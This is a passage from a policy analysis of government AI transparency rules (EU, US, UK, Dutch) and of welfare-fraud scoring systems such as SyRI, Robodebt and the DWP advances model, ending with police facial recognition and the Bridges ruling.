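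For most systems already in use by the start date, the duties apply only if someone significantly changes the design afterwards. Providers and users of public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. But a ministry that starts using a fraud score in November 2027 could run it for more than two and a half years before the Act's high-risk rules apply to it. Data protection law would still give claimants some protection in the meantime.

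The legislators' argument about standards is reasonable for the duty to test accuracy, which is hard to meet or enforce without an agreed way to test. It is a weaker argument for postponing the duty to tell people that a system exists. The postponement doesn't mention the registration rules, but they apply to systems that the postponed rules define, so most public bodies will probably not register anything before the end of 2027.

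### The US "high-impact" category

The US scheme comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are run. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that certain uses meet this definition, including many in law enforcement, biometric identification and decisions about federal benefits.

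An agency can rebut the presumption on its own. Under OMB wording in records that the ACLU (2025) published, each agency's chief AI officer is in charge of the process for determining which uses are high-impact. If a use qualifies, the agency must test it before deployment, assess and monitor its impact, train staff, build in fail-safes, and let people appeal and give feedback. The chief AI officer may waive one of these practices for a particular system after finding in writing that the practice would increase overall risks or unacceptably impede critical operations. Small, short pilots are exempt. OMB told agencies to stop using any high-impact system that didn't comply by 3 April 2026.

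Most disputes are about the words "a principal basis". Just Security argues that a principal basis need only be an important factor in a decision, not the predominant one. DHS has taken a narrower view. In an earlier inventory, it appears to have treated many tools as harmless to rights because a human reviewed the output. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found at least 58 project descriptions that mentioned automation, while DHS listed only one project as significantly affecting rights or safety without human intervention.

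The same reading shapes the inventory that DHS published in January 2026. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) gives the totals for active uses:

| DHS rating | Uses |
|---|---|
| High-impact | 51 |
| Presumed high-impact, but DHS determined otherwise | 46 |
| Not high-impact | 108 |

DHS rebutted the presumption almost as often as it accepted the rating. One of the 46 systems is ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that uses generative AI to extract information from records such as warrants and criminal histories for ICE's deportation officers. DHS argues that the tool only outputs standardised addresses and that these aren't a principal basis for any decision. An address doesn't determine whether someone is deportable, but it does determine where officers go, and they may find someone other than the person they are looking for.

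DHS updated the inventory in July, three months after OMB's deadline. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), DHS had generally filled in the safeguards for its high-impact systems, but other entries lost information. CBP withdrew the high-impact rating from an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and erased the app's safeguard information. ICE moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot", although it had been operational since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard fields, which had all read "in-progress". Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, said that once DHS decides a system is lower-risk, "the file gets thinner".

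This is the same problem as with the field that EU legislators deleted. When an official decides that a listed system is harmless, outsiders most need to check that decision, but under both schemes the official publishes less about it.

The update also did some good. The Transportation Security Administration raised the rating of a screening tool to high-impact, and ICE published what Bowman called a good disclosure of its translation software, covering the vendor, the risks and the ways of reducing them. ICE also retired the Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated people awaiting immigration decisions from one to five on how likely they were to abscond. It's hard to know whether publicity contributed to the score's retirement, but outsiders could see that it had been retired.

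### What one published entry contains

Mobile Fortify is a phone app with which immigration agents check who someone is, and DHS listed it as high-impact in January 2026. This is how the ICE entry stood then, by FedScoop's account:

- **Purpose.** The app compares facial images and fingerprints with agency records to help agents verify identities. Agents had used it since May 2025.
- **Errors.** ICE was still doing its pre-deployment testing, eight months after deployment, so it had no finished test from which to report how often the app picks the wrong person. It had set up no appeal process for someone who wants to contest a result, and no adequate fail-safe.
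- **People affected.** ICE hadn't finished its impact assessment or identified any potential impacts.
- **Data sharing.** The stated purpose refers to "agency records", which doesn't settle whose records an agent can search or what happens to the picture of a person who isn't in them. ICE was still developing its monitoring for privacy violations.

Of the four questions, the entry properly answers only the one about purpose. To its credit, ICE was candid about the gaps, which probably explain why the entry drew so much attention.

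Other entries have similar gaps. ICTworks' *Critical Analysis of 2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) examined ten entries, including the Hurricane Score, and noted where agencies gave no implementation detail, validation data or analysis of how performance differs between groups. It chose the ten cases deliberately and warns against applying its conclusions to all of the roughly 1,700 entries in the 2024 inventory.

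Federal AI inventories have improved. About three years after a 2020 order created them, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found most of them incomplete or inaccurate.

### The British and Dutch registers

An algorithm register is a published list of the algorithms a public body uses, with a description of each. The UK's version is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government introduced in November 2021. It covers tools that significantly influence a decision with public effect or interact directly with the public, and it doesn't rate their risk. The public body fills in a two-tier template for each tool. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes the tiers as a plain-language summary for the general public and a detailed account for experts.

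Since 2025, central government departments and many of the public bodies attached to them have had to publish these records. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, puts the total at 125 records in spring 2026. By the end of 2025, departments had published records for all the in-scope tools they had identified by that March. The target did not cover the departments' associated public bodies, and the duty doesn't extend to police forces or local councils, which run some of the systems that affect people most, such as street facial recognition.

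The UK has a separate policy on scope and exemptions, and departments can withhold sensitive information on grounds similar to those in freedom-of-information law. Departments also describe their own systems in the published records. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* reports the government's assurance that, wherever civil servants use a tool to make quicker decisions, the records show how trained staff are involved. That information doesn't include how often the staff disagree with the tool.

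The Dutch government opened its national algorithm register in December 2022. Ministries, municipalities and other public bodies submit entries, each classified as a high-risk AI system, an "impactful" algorithm, or other. The template covers the system's purpose, legal basis, data, human involvement and risk management, so a careful official can write a much fuller entry than the EU's register requires.

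Publication was voluntary at first, and the Dutch register had a few hundred entries by the end of 2024. Agencies may leave out algorithms when publication would harm investigations or security. The more serious problem was that agencies simply did not publish many of their systems. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the government's spending, counted 433 AI systems at central government bodies and found only about 5% of them, or roughly 20, in the register. Not all of the 433 were in use yet.

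### One benefits tool under four schemes

Suppose a welfare office uses software to rank 40,000 new benefit claims by how much they deserve checking. Caseworkers open the top 2,000 and make every decision themselves.

| Scheme | How it treats the tool | What the public can read | How the office might avoid the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk, whoever makes the final decision | Purpose, data, basic logic, summaries of impact assessments | Switch it on before December 2027 and wait until August 2030 |
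| US memorandum | Probably presumed high-impact, if a federal agency runs it | An inventory entry | Determine that the caseworker's review is the real basis for decisions, or run it as a pilot |
| UK standard | In scope, with no risk rating | A summary and a technical record | Withhold sensitive details |
| Dutch register | High-risk AI system or "impactful" algorithm | Purpose, legal basis, data, role of staff | Not publish, as most bodies did in 2024 |

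The EU and US answers differ because caseworkers review the claims after the software ranks them. Suppose they clear 1,700 of the 2,000 claims. No claimant lost money because of the software alone, and a US official could say that a human made every decision. But 1,700 people waited longer and had to produce documents because of the ranking. The Commission counts that delay as a reason to call the tool high-risk, whereas under the OMB test officials could dispute how much the ranking influenced the final decisions. The tool could still meet the OMB test on Just Security's reading of "a principal basis".

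Britain takes a more modest approach. A department must publish a record whether or not it thinks a tool is dangerous, so it gains nothing by arguing that the tool isn't dangerous. For the same reason, a record doesn't show that a tool deserves more attention than a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours.

Whether and where a tool is listed can depend as much on who runs it as on what it does. OMB's memorandum doesn't bind the state governments that run food stamps and unemployment insurance, and a British council that used the software for housing benefit would have no duty to publish a record. In the EU, if a police unit used a similar ranking to find criminal fraud, its entry would probably go into the closed section.

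### The case for secrecy

Governments have legitimate reasons to withhold some details of their AI systems. If a welfare office publishes the details that raise a fraud score, dishonest claimants will change them. The police don't want suspects to learn what a tool can't detect. *Designing transparency for government AI* adds that a technical description may help cyberattackers. The US Justice Department says it applied the standard from freedom-of-information law to sensitive cases and preferred partial release to withholding a whole entry (DOJ, 2025). It acknowledged that its 2025 inventory was incomplete, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. DHS also limits its inventory to uses that are neither classified nor sensitive, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025).

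Critics mostly accept that some secrets are legitimate but object to how broad the exceptions are. Nayyar, Sengupta and Venturini (2026), in *AI in Public Sector Transparency Tool*, reviewed 27 transparency initiatives for a civil-society network that UNESCO facilitates. They argue that broad exceptions make it easy to refuse information of public interest, and that supervisory authorities often lack the mandate, money and skills to monitor how the state uses AI. Affected people sometimes don't know that software played any part in decisions about them. *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), a survey by the Global Partnership on AI, calls information about how the state makes such decisions "indispensable to protecting the right to due process".

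The arguments for secrecy also don't justify what the public EU register leaves out. It has no field for error rates, the number of people a system scores, or the other agencies that receive the data. Learning that 85% of flagged claims turn out to be honest doesn't help a fraudster or a hacker. The inner workings of a score do need protecting, but the EU's public entries for benefit systems include a basic description of them.

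The closed section for police and border systems is also hard to defend on these grounds. Keeping entries from suspects is a good reason to close the section to the public, but it doesn't explain why the Commission and national authorities also get shorter entries.

Nayyar and colleagues propose a template that civil society groups can fill in themselves. It would include systems that governments have abandoned, so that others can learn from the failures. DHS does list some of its retired systems, such as the Hurricane Score. But in July it deleted the entry for AskTSA, an assistant that had helped staff sort passengers' questions since December 2024, and gave no reason.

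### A benefit theme at the India AI Impact Summit

Registers at least require officials to write about particular systems, whereas a government can associate itself with beneficial AI by hosting a summit, without describing any system. India did so in February 2026 with the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, organised around the themes of people, planet and progress.

Amnesty International said the India AI Impact Summit secured no concrete commitments to stop "destructive practices" by governments and companies. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports that Amnesty named predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare administration, and said voluntary pledges could not replace enforceable rules. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, had predicted "little more than spectacle". A coalition of other groups complained that the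 summit had largely ignored grassroots organisations' calls for transparency duties and independent oversight.

Amnesty's standard was demanding, because summits like this rarely produce binding law, and one of the themes in New Delhi was "Safe and Trusted AI", which specifically included transparency. Its criticism is more persuasive when applied to India's own systems. In April 2024 Amnesty had warned that automated social protection in India and elsewhere could deny people essential benefits because of flawed data, biased algorithms and too little human oversight. Hosting the summit didn't oblige the Indian government to publish error rates for its systems, or even a list of them.

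## Welfare-fraud detection and the measurement of public benefit

Welfare offices usually justify fraud-detection software by saying that it protects public money. Outsiders can check this more easily than a claim of "social good", because an office can count both fraud and money. To support the claim, the office would have to report:

- how much fraud the software finds that existing checks would have missed;
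- how much money comes back, after paying for the software and the checks it triggers;
- how many honest people the software flags, and what then happens to them;
- how many people give up money they are entitled to because they fear an investigation.

Agencies often publish only the total fraud they found in a year, which answers none of these questions.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a hypothetical benefit has 100,000 claimants, of whom 2% (2,000 people) commit fraud. The office buys software that catches 70% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else, so it flags 1,400 fraudsters and 9,800 honest people. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 1,400 out of 11,200, or 12.5%. Seven out of eight people the office investigates have therefore done nothing wrong. The office could still truthfully say that its software is about six times better than chance,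 because random checks would find fraud only 2% of the time.

The office can also raise the threshold, the score above which the software flags a claim. Suppose a higher threshold catches 40% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 2% of other claimants. The table below shows the financial result for both settings. It assumes the office gets back €1,500 from each fraudster, a check costs €100, and the software costs €300,000 a year. It also assumes the office keeps its existing checks, which would have found half of these fraudsters anyway.

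| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters flagged | 1,400 | 800 |
| Honest people flagged | 9,800 | 1,960 |
| Precision | 12.5% | 29% |
| Money recovered | €2.1 million | €1.2 million |
| Money that existing checks would have missed | €1.05 million | €0.6 million |
| Cost of software and checks | €1.42 million | €0.58 million |
| Net result | Loss of €370,000 | Gain of €24,000 |

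At the lower threshold, the office can truthfully announce that its software recovered €2.1 million, even though the software loses money. The higher threshold misses 600 more fraudsters but roughly breaks even. The software would look better if it replaced the office's old checks, because the office could then count the staff time saved.

The table leaves out people who stop claiming. If some fraudsters stop, the public gains. But if 1% of the 98,000 honest claimants also stop claiming a benefit worth €5,000 a year, 980 people lose a total of €4.9 million a year. The office's accounts would show this as lower spending, and a careless evaluator would count it as a success.

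Published figures seldom allow a calculation like this one. DutchNews.nl (2018) cited a newspaper report that several Dutch councils used software trained on known fraud cases, and that half of the 100 people it identified were cheating. That is a precision of 50%, far higher than the invented system's. But it is hard to judge how much the software helped without knowing how many claimants the councils scored, or how many cheats a caseworker would have found in the same files.

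To learn how common fraud is, an office has to investigate a random sample. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), Britain's benefits ministry, does this each year for its largest benefits. But deciding what counts as fraud is partly a matter of judgement. According to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), DWP counts an overpayment as fraud when the claimant gave wrong information and officials suspect intent. The auditors also think DWP blames claimants for some of its own mistakes. For example, it can class an overpayment as a claimant's error when the person failed to declare another benefit that DWP's own records show.

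### SyRI, childcare benefits and Robodebt

System Risk Indication (SyRI) was a Dutch government tool that combined records on work, tax, benefits, housing and debts to find people likely to be committing fraud. Public bodies ran it on particular neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones. Its declared benefit was less fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2019 that SyRI hadn't yet led to a single fraudster.

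Civil society groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI law breached the right to private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. It objected that the state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so nobody could check how SyRI reached its results or whether it discriminated. The court therefore never had to decide how well SyRI worked.

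In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the damage came largely from what officials did after an application was flagged. The tax authority, which paid the benefit, used a self-learning model to choose applications for manual checks. The model gave applicants without Dutch nationality a higher risk score, and the officials doing the checks were not told why a score was high. If they found a small mistake, such as a missing signature, the authority often demanded the whole benefit back, which could come to tens of thousands of euros.

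The Dutch childcare benefits scandal affected tens of thousands of parents. Many fell into debt, and some lost their homes or custody of their children. Lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament spent years exposing this. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and the government resigned in January 2021. Precision, the share of flagged cases that are actually fraud, would have revealed little of this, because it would have been the same if the wrong flags had caused only annoyance.

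From 2015, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no machine learning, compared people's benefit records with their yearly income from the tax office. Where the two didn't match, it spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her A$26,000 averages out at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the scheme would treat her as having earned that much in every fortnight she was unemployed, even though she had honestly reported no income, and send her a bill. She would then have to prove the bill wrong, perhaps with payslips from years before.

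The Australian government had promised that Robodebt would produce large savings. In 2019, a legal aid test case forced it to concede that a debt based on averaged income was unlawful. A federal judge later put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, against some 433,000 people. The Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, recorded savings of roughly A$400 million and costs of nearly A$1 billion, so the scheme failed even as a way to protect public money. A small test on people whose fortnightly earnings the government already knew would have exposed the error.

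### Britain's advances model

New claimants of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, wait about five weeks for their first payment, so they can ask for a repayable advance. After requests moved online, auditors estimated that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had received about 100,000 fraudulent ones in 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million. DWP responded with several controls, including a machine-learning model that scores each request. High-risk requests go to an employee, who approves or rejects them. The benefit DWP declared was protecting public money without asking every claimant for more evidence.

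The Public Law Project, a British charity, used freedom-of-information law to get the first fairness figures released. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an 11-page internal document that showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP then published a fuller analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how likely the model was to flag each group and how likely a flag was to be correct, meaning that the employee rejected the request. A ratio of 1 means no difference from the comparison group.

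| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model flags people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often and is wrong about them more often, so they fare worse on both measures. (Claimants over 65 had a ratio of 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.) The model's flags are about as reliable for non-UK nationals as for everyone else, but more of their honest requests are checked. If the model flagged 10 of every 1,000 requests from UK nationals and two of those were fraudulent, eight honest people would face a check. At the published ratios, it would flag about 23 of every 1,000 requests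 from non-UK nationals, and about 18 of those would be honest.

DWP's explanation for the disparities by age and nationality is that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so their requests can resemble honest ones from a particular group. This is plausible, and it means honest members of the group face extra checks because of other people's crimes. DWP saw "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities.

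The consequences of a wrong flag are also much milder than in the Dutch scandal. Half of the people whom the model flagged and an employee then approved were paid within a day of asking, while the others in DWP's comparison were paid the same day. DWP also takes the sensible precautions of not showing the employee the risk rating, not disclosing that the model made the referral, and including some low-risk requests among those the employee reviews.

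DWP could test only age, one of the nine characteristics that British equality law protects, because too few of the people the model flagged had answered the optional questions about the others. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, was more satisfied. DWP gave it access to classified information, and IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) concludes that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". That doesn't account for the ratio of 2.27, since a model can flag one nationality more often by relying on details that correlate with nationality.

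DWP also reports that flagged requests are 2.9 times as likely to be fraudulent as those in a random sample. It calculated this from the share of fraudulent requests in each group, but its assessment gives only the ratio. If 1% of all requests are fraudulent, about 3% of flagged requests are. DWP's highest estimate of fraud and error on advances is £60 million out of £800 million, or 7.5%. If the same share of requests were fraudulent, about 22% of flagged requests would be, so most of the people flagged would still be honest.

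The model's direct savings are small. In its assessment, DWP says the model helped cut advances fraud by more than half. Five months later its most senior official, Sir Peter Schofield, told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, 2025). He credited DWP's controls as a whole with preventing far more fraud indirectly. That may be right, but DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure exactly how many requests are fraudulent.

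Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, calculates this as at most £1.6 million a year and reports that DWP did not say whether the model had cost more than that. Citing the figures, Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project questioned whether the tool was proportionate. DWP replied that the model was three times better at identifying fraud risk and that "real people always make the final call". In July 2026, it sent a letter about the model's effectiveness to the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending (Public Accounts Committee, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026).

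### Reviews by staff, and the next British model

DWP has saved much more by having staff go through Universal Credit claims in what it calls Targeted Case Reviews. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) credits these with saving an estimated £581 million. Reviewers found 20% of the claims incorrect, when DWP had expected 24%. The reviews cost £300 million to £400 million a year, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises a Public Accounts Committee report. They also burden the people reviewed, four-fifths of whom had a correct claim. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review.

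A model that was better at choosing which claims to review could help claimants as well as the treasury. If it raised the share of reviewed claims that are incorrect from 20% to 30%, DWP could find the same number of incorrect claims while reviewing a third fewer people. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that DWP was testing a model for choosing reviews in November 2026, and that staff would make all the decisions. To show whether it works, DWP would have to publish the share of reviewed claims that were incorrect with and without the model, overall and for different groups of claimants.

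DWP's recent record on disclosing such figures is mixed. In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. DWP answered that it doesn't use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no numbers (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This may be literally true, because the advances model refers payment requests to an employee who decides on them. But the answer left out the roughly 7,000 rejections that DWP had already disclosed to another group of MPs. DWP has resisted campaigners more directly, and the Big Brother Watch report *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* describes how it went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

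### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam's Smart Check model scored social assistance applications to find those that needed a closer look, and an employee then examined them. The city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register describes a model trained on historical data with 15 data points. The city promises there to evaluate whether the new method is better for residents. It also lists equal treatment among the advantages, based on a bias analysis that covered age, country of birth and nationality. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, hoped to make the benefits system more efficient and remove bias from it, according to the Pulitzer Center.

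The first version of the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. To correct this, the developers gave some past cases more weight in training. When the city piloted the corrected version on real applications in 2023, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It also showed no clear advantage over caseworkers, and the city ended the project.

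The correction had worked on the old data, but the new applicants were different people, and a weighting that balances errors in one group of applicants can unbalance them in the next. The city discovered the imbalance only because it measured the errors again after switching the model on. If it had relied on its earlier analysis, the register entry would still describe the model as treating applicants equally.

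Outsiders learned the details of Amsterdam's failed pilot because the city gave reporters access to the model and its results. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) asks whether such programs can ever be fair. One failed pilot isn't enough to answer that, but it makes the other cases look worse. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that Rotterdam and the French agency that pays family benefits had never tested whether their fraud models disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

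### The French family-benefits score

That agency, CNAF, uses a score to help its inspectors find the files most at risk. CNAF (2026) explains that local offices also pick files after a system detects an inconsistency or someone reports one, and that the agency separately uses its data to find people missing out on benefits. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, reports that the algorithm analyses data on 32 million people and produces 13 million scores every month. Low income, unemployment, the minimum income benefit and disability benefits all raise the score.

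La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code of older versions of the software, which it published in 2023, and learned from it that the software selected poor people for checks more often. The pattern could have a fairly innocent cause. People on the minimum income must declare their earnings every three months, which gives them many chances to make a mistake, so software that looks for overpayments will learn to flag them. Even so, poor people undergo more checks because the state requires more paperwork from them.

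In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to annul CNAF's refusal to drop the score, according to La Quadrature du Net's submission. Their claim rests on data protection and the ban on discrimination. Ten more organisations joined in January 2026, and the Défenseur des droits, France's human rights ombudsman, has also taken part in the case.

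CNAF has responded by setting up an ethics committee that includes claimants' associations, writing a charter, and introducing a new model in January 2026. It presents these reforms as a strategy based on trust. It published the new model on its website, but according to La Quadrature du Net (2026), it told the court five days later that the source code of the current version had to stay secret, and did not mention the new one. In February 2026 the two sides were still exchanging written arguments.

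The financial results don't show whether the score is worth having. CNAF announced that it had detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up 13% from €449.2 million in 2024, out of 29.2 million checks. The new model can't have contributed to the 2025 total because it started in January 2026. The total also combines fraud inspectors found through the score with fraud they found in other ways, so it doesn't show how much the score added.

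### Sweden and Denmark

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, introduced a machine-learning system in 2013. The agency used it to find wrong payments to parents claiming money for days off work with a sick child. A high enough risk score automatically triggered an investigation, according to Computer Weekly. Government inspectors concluded in 2018 that the algorithm "does not meet equal treatment", but the agency dismissed their analysis as flawed. Computer Weekly also reports that a data protection officer who had worked at the agency warned in 2020 that its profiling of people had no legal basis.

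The system stayed in use after both warnings. In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published an analysis of data that the inspectors held, and found that the system disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on low incomes and people without a degree. The agency had refused to explain how the system worked, and maintained that it was legal and that people entitled to the benefit would get it.

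The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. Försäkringskassan stopped using the system to score parents during the inquiry, and IMY closed the case in a short decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*. Nobody ruled on whether the 12 years of scoring had been lawful.

In its 2026 plan for the government on wrong payments of sickness benefit, *Plan för genomförande av uppdrag att förebygga FUT inom sjukpenning*, Försäkringskassan still argues that risk profiles make good use of its resources and can find errors it would otherwise miss. It has run a combined check of this kind on sickness benefit since October 2025. The right test is whether the profiles find errors that other checks miss, and the inspectors' 2018 objection suggests adding a second test, on who gets checked.

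Denmark is the hardest of these countries to judge because outsiders have had the least to measure. Amnesty International reported in November 2024 that Udbetaling Danmark, the Danish benefits agency, and its partners used up to 60 algorithmic models to select people for fraud investigations. One model, "Really Single", predicts whether someone who claims benefits as a single person has a partner. Amnesty argued that unusual living arrangements, such as several generations sharing a home, can count against people. Another model identifies people with ties to countries outside the European Economic Area, who may be living abroad while claiming Danish benefits.

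Amnesty had partial access to the design of some models but not to the data it needed to compare error rates between groups. It therefore inferred from the models' inputs that they risk discriminating, which is weaker evidence than the British ratios. The agency rejected Amnesty's description of the system as social scoring and said that its own use of data had a legal basis. It could have answered the charge of discrimination more convincingly by publishing the error rates for each group.

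### The cost of fraud, and the bias of caseworkers

One good argument agencies have for scoring is that fraud is expensive. DWP estimates that it lost £6.8 billion to fraud in 2025–26, about 2.2% of benefit spending, according to the National Audit Office. DWP points out that this is the lowest rate since the pandemic, and it wants the rate to fall further.

The total supports spending on fraud detection in general, but it can't show that a particular piece of software works. In Britain, the government's independent forecaster attributes the rise in fraud and error mainly to people who made new claims during the pandemic, when DWP had relaxed its checks (OBR, 2026). It expects that rates fell partly because of new policies and partly because those people became a smaller share of claimants. A ministry that switched on a model when rates peaked would have seen fraud fall even if the model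 had no effect.

Benefits systems also pay some claimants too little. The same British accounts show £1.2 billion of underpayments due to official error, and £3.7 billion that claimants missed because they hadn't reported something that would have entitled them to more. Together these come to almost three-quarters of the fraud figure, and a score designed to detect only overpayments will identify none of these underpayments.

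The other argument, and the strongest reason to try a model, is that human caseworkers are biased too and nobody can audit their hunches. People do make false accusations without software. Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026) reports that DWP cancelled almost 200 fines from 2023 to 2025 because of procedural errors and insufficient evidence. But a model trained on caseworkers' past investigations can inherit their bias, much as patrol software can from arrest records. To show that a model is fairer, an agency has to compare it with caseworkers on the same applications, as Amsterdam tried to do.

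Random checks would avoid both kinds of bias in choosing whom to investigate. They would also keep that choice from being challenged in court, which matters to CNAF. Participants at a meeting of its ethics committee noted that the Council of Europe has since 2017 urged agencies either to select people at random or to justify targeting very rigorously (CNAF, 2025). They also warned that a court might treat a score as an automated decision if it largely determines the outcome, even when a person takes part.

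If the office in the invented system checked 11,200 people at random, it would find 224 fraudsters, about a sixth of the 1,400 the software finds. It would also check 10,976 honest people, only about 1,200 more than the software does. But random selection would spread the checks equally, which matters much more where a check can cause a family to lose its income. An office can also check a few thousand people at random alongside its model to estimate the fraud rate, the model's precision and the number of fraudsters it misses.

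## Police use of AI and the test of necessity and proportionality

Police forces usually present their AI as a matter of public safety. The web page *Live Facial Recognition*, from London's Metropolitan Police, lists preventing crime, finding wanted criminals and safeguarding vulnerable people as uses of the technology, "all to keep the people we serve safe". European judges have an established method for deciding how far such an aim can justify interfering with privacy, free speech or freedom of assembly, and it requires much more than a worthy aim.

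### Five questions for a police force

The method comes from the European Convention on Human Rights. British judges check that the police acted under a proper law, then apply a four-part test, which the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020) sets out. In plain words, they ask:

1. **Is there a clear law?** Published rules must limit where and against whom officers use the tool, so that its use doesn't depend on one officer's whim.
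2. **Is the aim legitimate,** and important enough to justify limiting a right?
3. **Does the tool contribute to the aim?** Lawyers call this a "rational connection", and the bar is low. How much the tool contributes matters later, in the balance.
4. **Could the police use less intrusive means** without giving up too much of the aim?
5. **Is the balance fair** between what the community gains and how severely the tool affects people?

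The label "public safety" identifies only the aim of a police AI system. Article 8 of the Convention lists public safety among the aims for which a state may interfere with private life, and opponents rarely contest that aim. A police force that invokes public safety still has to show its rules, its results, the alternatives it considered and the burden on the people it scans.

### Watchlists, thresholds and false alerts

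Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a street camera with a watchlist, a set of photographs of people the police want to find. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), a High Court ruling on the London system, describes how it works. The software gives each face a similarity score against every photograph and sends an alert if a score exceeds the force's threshold. An officer then compares the two pictures and decides whether to approach the person. The software immediately deletes the facial data of everyone who triggered no alert.

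A false alert wrongly matches a passer-by to someone on the watchlist. A force can reduce false alerts by raising the threshold for a match, but the software then misses more of the people it is supposed to find. A longer watchlist produces more false alerts. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the London software at a threshold of 0.6 and found one false alert per 60,000 faces with 1,000 people on the watchlist, and one per 6,000 faces with 10,000 people. The Metropolitan Police has since raised the threshold to 0.64.

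### What South Wales Police got wrong

South Wales Police tried live facial recognition about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019 and scanned perhaps 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who wasn't on any watchlist, was near the cameras twice, once on a Cardiff shopping street and once at an arms fair. He sued and lost, then won on three of his five grounds of appeal. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary* (2020) gives the reasons:

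- The rules were too loose. One watchlist category was simply people about whom the force wanted intelligence, and no document limited where officers could put the cameras. The force could only point to a sentence recording that it had used them at all sorts of events, which describes past practice and doesn't restrict anyone.
- The force had written its data protection impact assessment on the assumption that it wasn't infringing anyone's right to privacy.
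- The force hadn't taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The judges saw no clear evidence that it was, but the law required the force to look.

Bridges lost his argument on fair balance. The judges thought that the potential benefits were great and the effect on him was negligible. His lawyers wanted the court to count the effect on everyone else who had walked past the cameras. The Court of Appeal refused, reasoning that a negligible effect doesn't become weightier because other people also experience it, and that the exercise isn't "simple multiplication". It accepted that a court might need to consider everyone affected when someone challenges a general policy rather than two particular deployments.

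If the intrusion doesn't grow with the number of scans, then checking every face in the country every day is no more intrusive than checking Bridges twice, which is hard to believe. Under the Metropolitan Police's own policy, by contrast, officers must treat a deployment as less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects.

### The London policy in court

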